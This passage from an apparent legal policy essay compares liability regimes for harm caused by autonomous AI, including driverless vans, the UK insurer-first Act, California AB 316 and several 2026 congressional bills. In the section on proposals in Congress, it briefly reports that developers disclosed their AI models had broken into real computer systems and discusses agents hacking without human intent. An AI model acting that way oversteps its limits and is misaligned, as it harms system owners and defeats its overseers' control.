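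The van is more like a horse than a tiger, since it is useful, usually safe, and has bolted once. Under the rule for horses, a court would have to decide whether the firm "knew" of the danger, which would be as hard as deciding whether the developer could have discovered the defect. The first victim might also lose, even though the second would win. Treating the van as a tiger would avoid the question of knowledge, but strict liability for tigers is partly meant to discourage people from keeping them. Discouraging driverless vans would lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers.

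The same objection applies to the rule for blasting with explosives. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone takes care. A van that drives more safely than an ordinary driver hardly qualifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, uses the analogy more narrowly. It would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable for disasters such as mass casualties from a bioweapon. The analogy fits that danger better, but the bill would not cover harm to one woman at a bus stop.

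### Insurers that pay first

Britain's 2018 Act would help her most directly. She could claim from the van's insurer if she proved that the van was officially recognised as self-driving, that it was driving itself, and that it caused her injury. It would not matter whether anyone had been careless. If the van had no insurance, its owner would be liable instead.

Goudkamp explains why Parliament did not simply leave victims to sue the manufacturer. A victim might not know which company in a group was responsible, the company might be abroad, and product liability claims in the United Kingdom are expensive and seldom succeed. The insurer faces these problems instead if it tries to recover what it has paid.

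In this case the insurer might recover nothing, and people who pay premiums in Britain would bear the cost even if the developer was overseas. The accident would then affect the developer only indirectly, if insurers charged more to cover its vans and customers bought another make. Insurers can more easily notice than individual victims that one make of van has many strange accidents, so the risk of losing sales could be a significant incentive for the developer once insurers have enough claims to compare.

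The Act leaves gaps because it treats a vehicle as "driving itself" only if nobody controls it and nobody needs to monitor it. Goudkamp imagines a car that does need monitoring and hits a pedestrian after a fault that gives its attentive driver no time to react. The pedestrian has no claim under the Act, because the car was not driving itself, and none against the driver, who was not careless. An insurer also has reason to argue that a person was driving when that person's fault would be hard to prove.

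The standard of a careful human becomes relevant again when the victim was partly to blame. Courts reduce compensation by comparing the victim's fault with the defendant's, but here the defendant is an insurer that has done nothing wrong. The Act therefore treats the vehicle's behaviour as fault and requires the court to make the same reduction as in a claim against another person, whom the Act does not identify. Goudkamp suggests that this person may be an imaginary motorist who drove as the vehicle did, and calls the provisions an embarrassment.

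### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out the argument that Rivers understood Air Canada to be making about its chatbot, and would make it harder for developers to argue that their own system's behaviour was a superseding cause.

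The law stops companies from treating the machine as the wrongdoer, but it does not make them liable when nobody did wrong. The woman would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else.

### Proposals in Congress

In autumn 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, members of Congress proposed going further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil replied with a warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own.

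Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the hacking law to impose civil and criminal liability on operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Reasonable" and "should have known" are negligence terms, so a developer that took every sensible precaution would have a good defence. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the van.

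At a hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended a stricter rule that would make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI cyber incident, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The other Republicans on the panel showed little enthusiasm for new rules and mostly stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

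Only one of the autumn proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, clearly abandons fault. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. If the van counted as an agent, the woman could recover damages from the developer by proving only that the van caused her injury.

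Leading senators from both parties discussed a different approach in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but did not specify what would count as reasonable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws, so it might have displaced AB 316 without giving victims anything comparable.

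None of these proposals has become law. The AI LEAD Act and other unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on AI testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump, who could veto them, has said the government's existing powers are sufficient.

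### The case for keeping fault

Strict liability does not necessarily make companies more careful. A company that could halve its expected losses from $1 million by spending $200,000 on tests would buy the tests under either rule. Under negligence it would pay only the $200,000, leaving victims to bear the remaining $500,000 in losses, while under strict liability it would pay the full $700,000. The rule changes who bears the remaining loss, and therefore the price of the service and how widely people use it. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, which matters for errors that nobody yet understands.

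Strict liability for the developer gives everyone else less incentive to take care. If the developer always paid, the delivery firm would have less reason to keep its vans off icy streets or clean their sensors. Most strict liability rules partly address this by reducing compensation for careless victims or letting the payer recover money from careless users. The British Act, for example, lets an insurer limit its liability if the policyholder unreasonably failed to install a safety-critical update. Each exception requires deciding what a reasonable user would have done, which brings back some of the cost and uncertainty of a negligence trial.

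Strict liability for machines alone could also slow the adoption of systems that are only slightly safer than people. Goudkamp raises a related point about fairness, since a pedestrian does not choose which kind of vehicle hits her. One answer is to use the same rule for machines and people. The British government considered having all injured people claim from their own insurers, whatever kind of vehicle was involved, but thought the change would be too disruptive and costly.

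Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes laws written for particular technologies. Legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and their rules can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect large companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. Dickinson would leave courts to apply general principles as cases arise. This is a reasonable warning about detailed AI statutes but a weaker argument against strict liability, which judges developed for dangerous animals and explosives long before computers existed. Courts also could not easily create an arrangement like Britain's, which depends on compulsory insurance.

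A special rule for AI also invites arguments about what AI caused. Lior notes that it can be extremely hard to decide whether an accident merely involved AI or resulted from it. That is easy with an empty van, but not when a doctor hesitates over a program's recommendation, changes the dose slightly and then follows it. If the developer is strictly liable and the doctor only has to take reasonable care, the patient's lawyer will blame the program and the developer will blame the doctor. The European directive covers all kinds of software, so nobody has to decide whether a program is intelligent enough to count as AI, but the court would still have to decide whether the program's advice or the doctor's change to it injured the patient.
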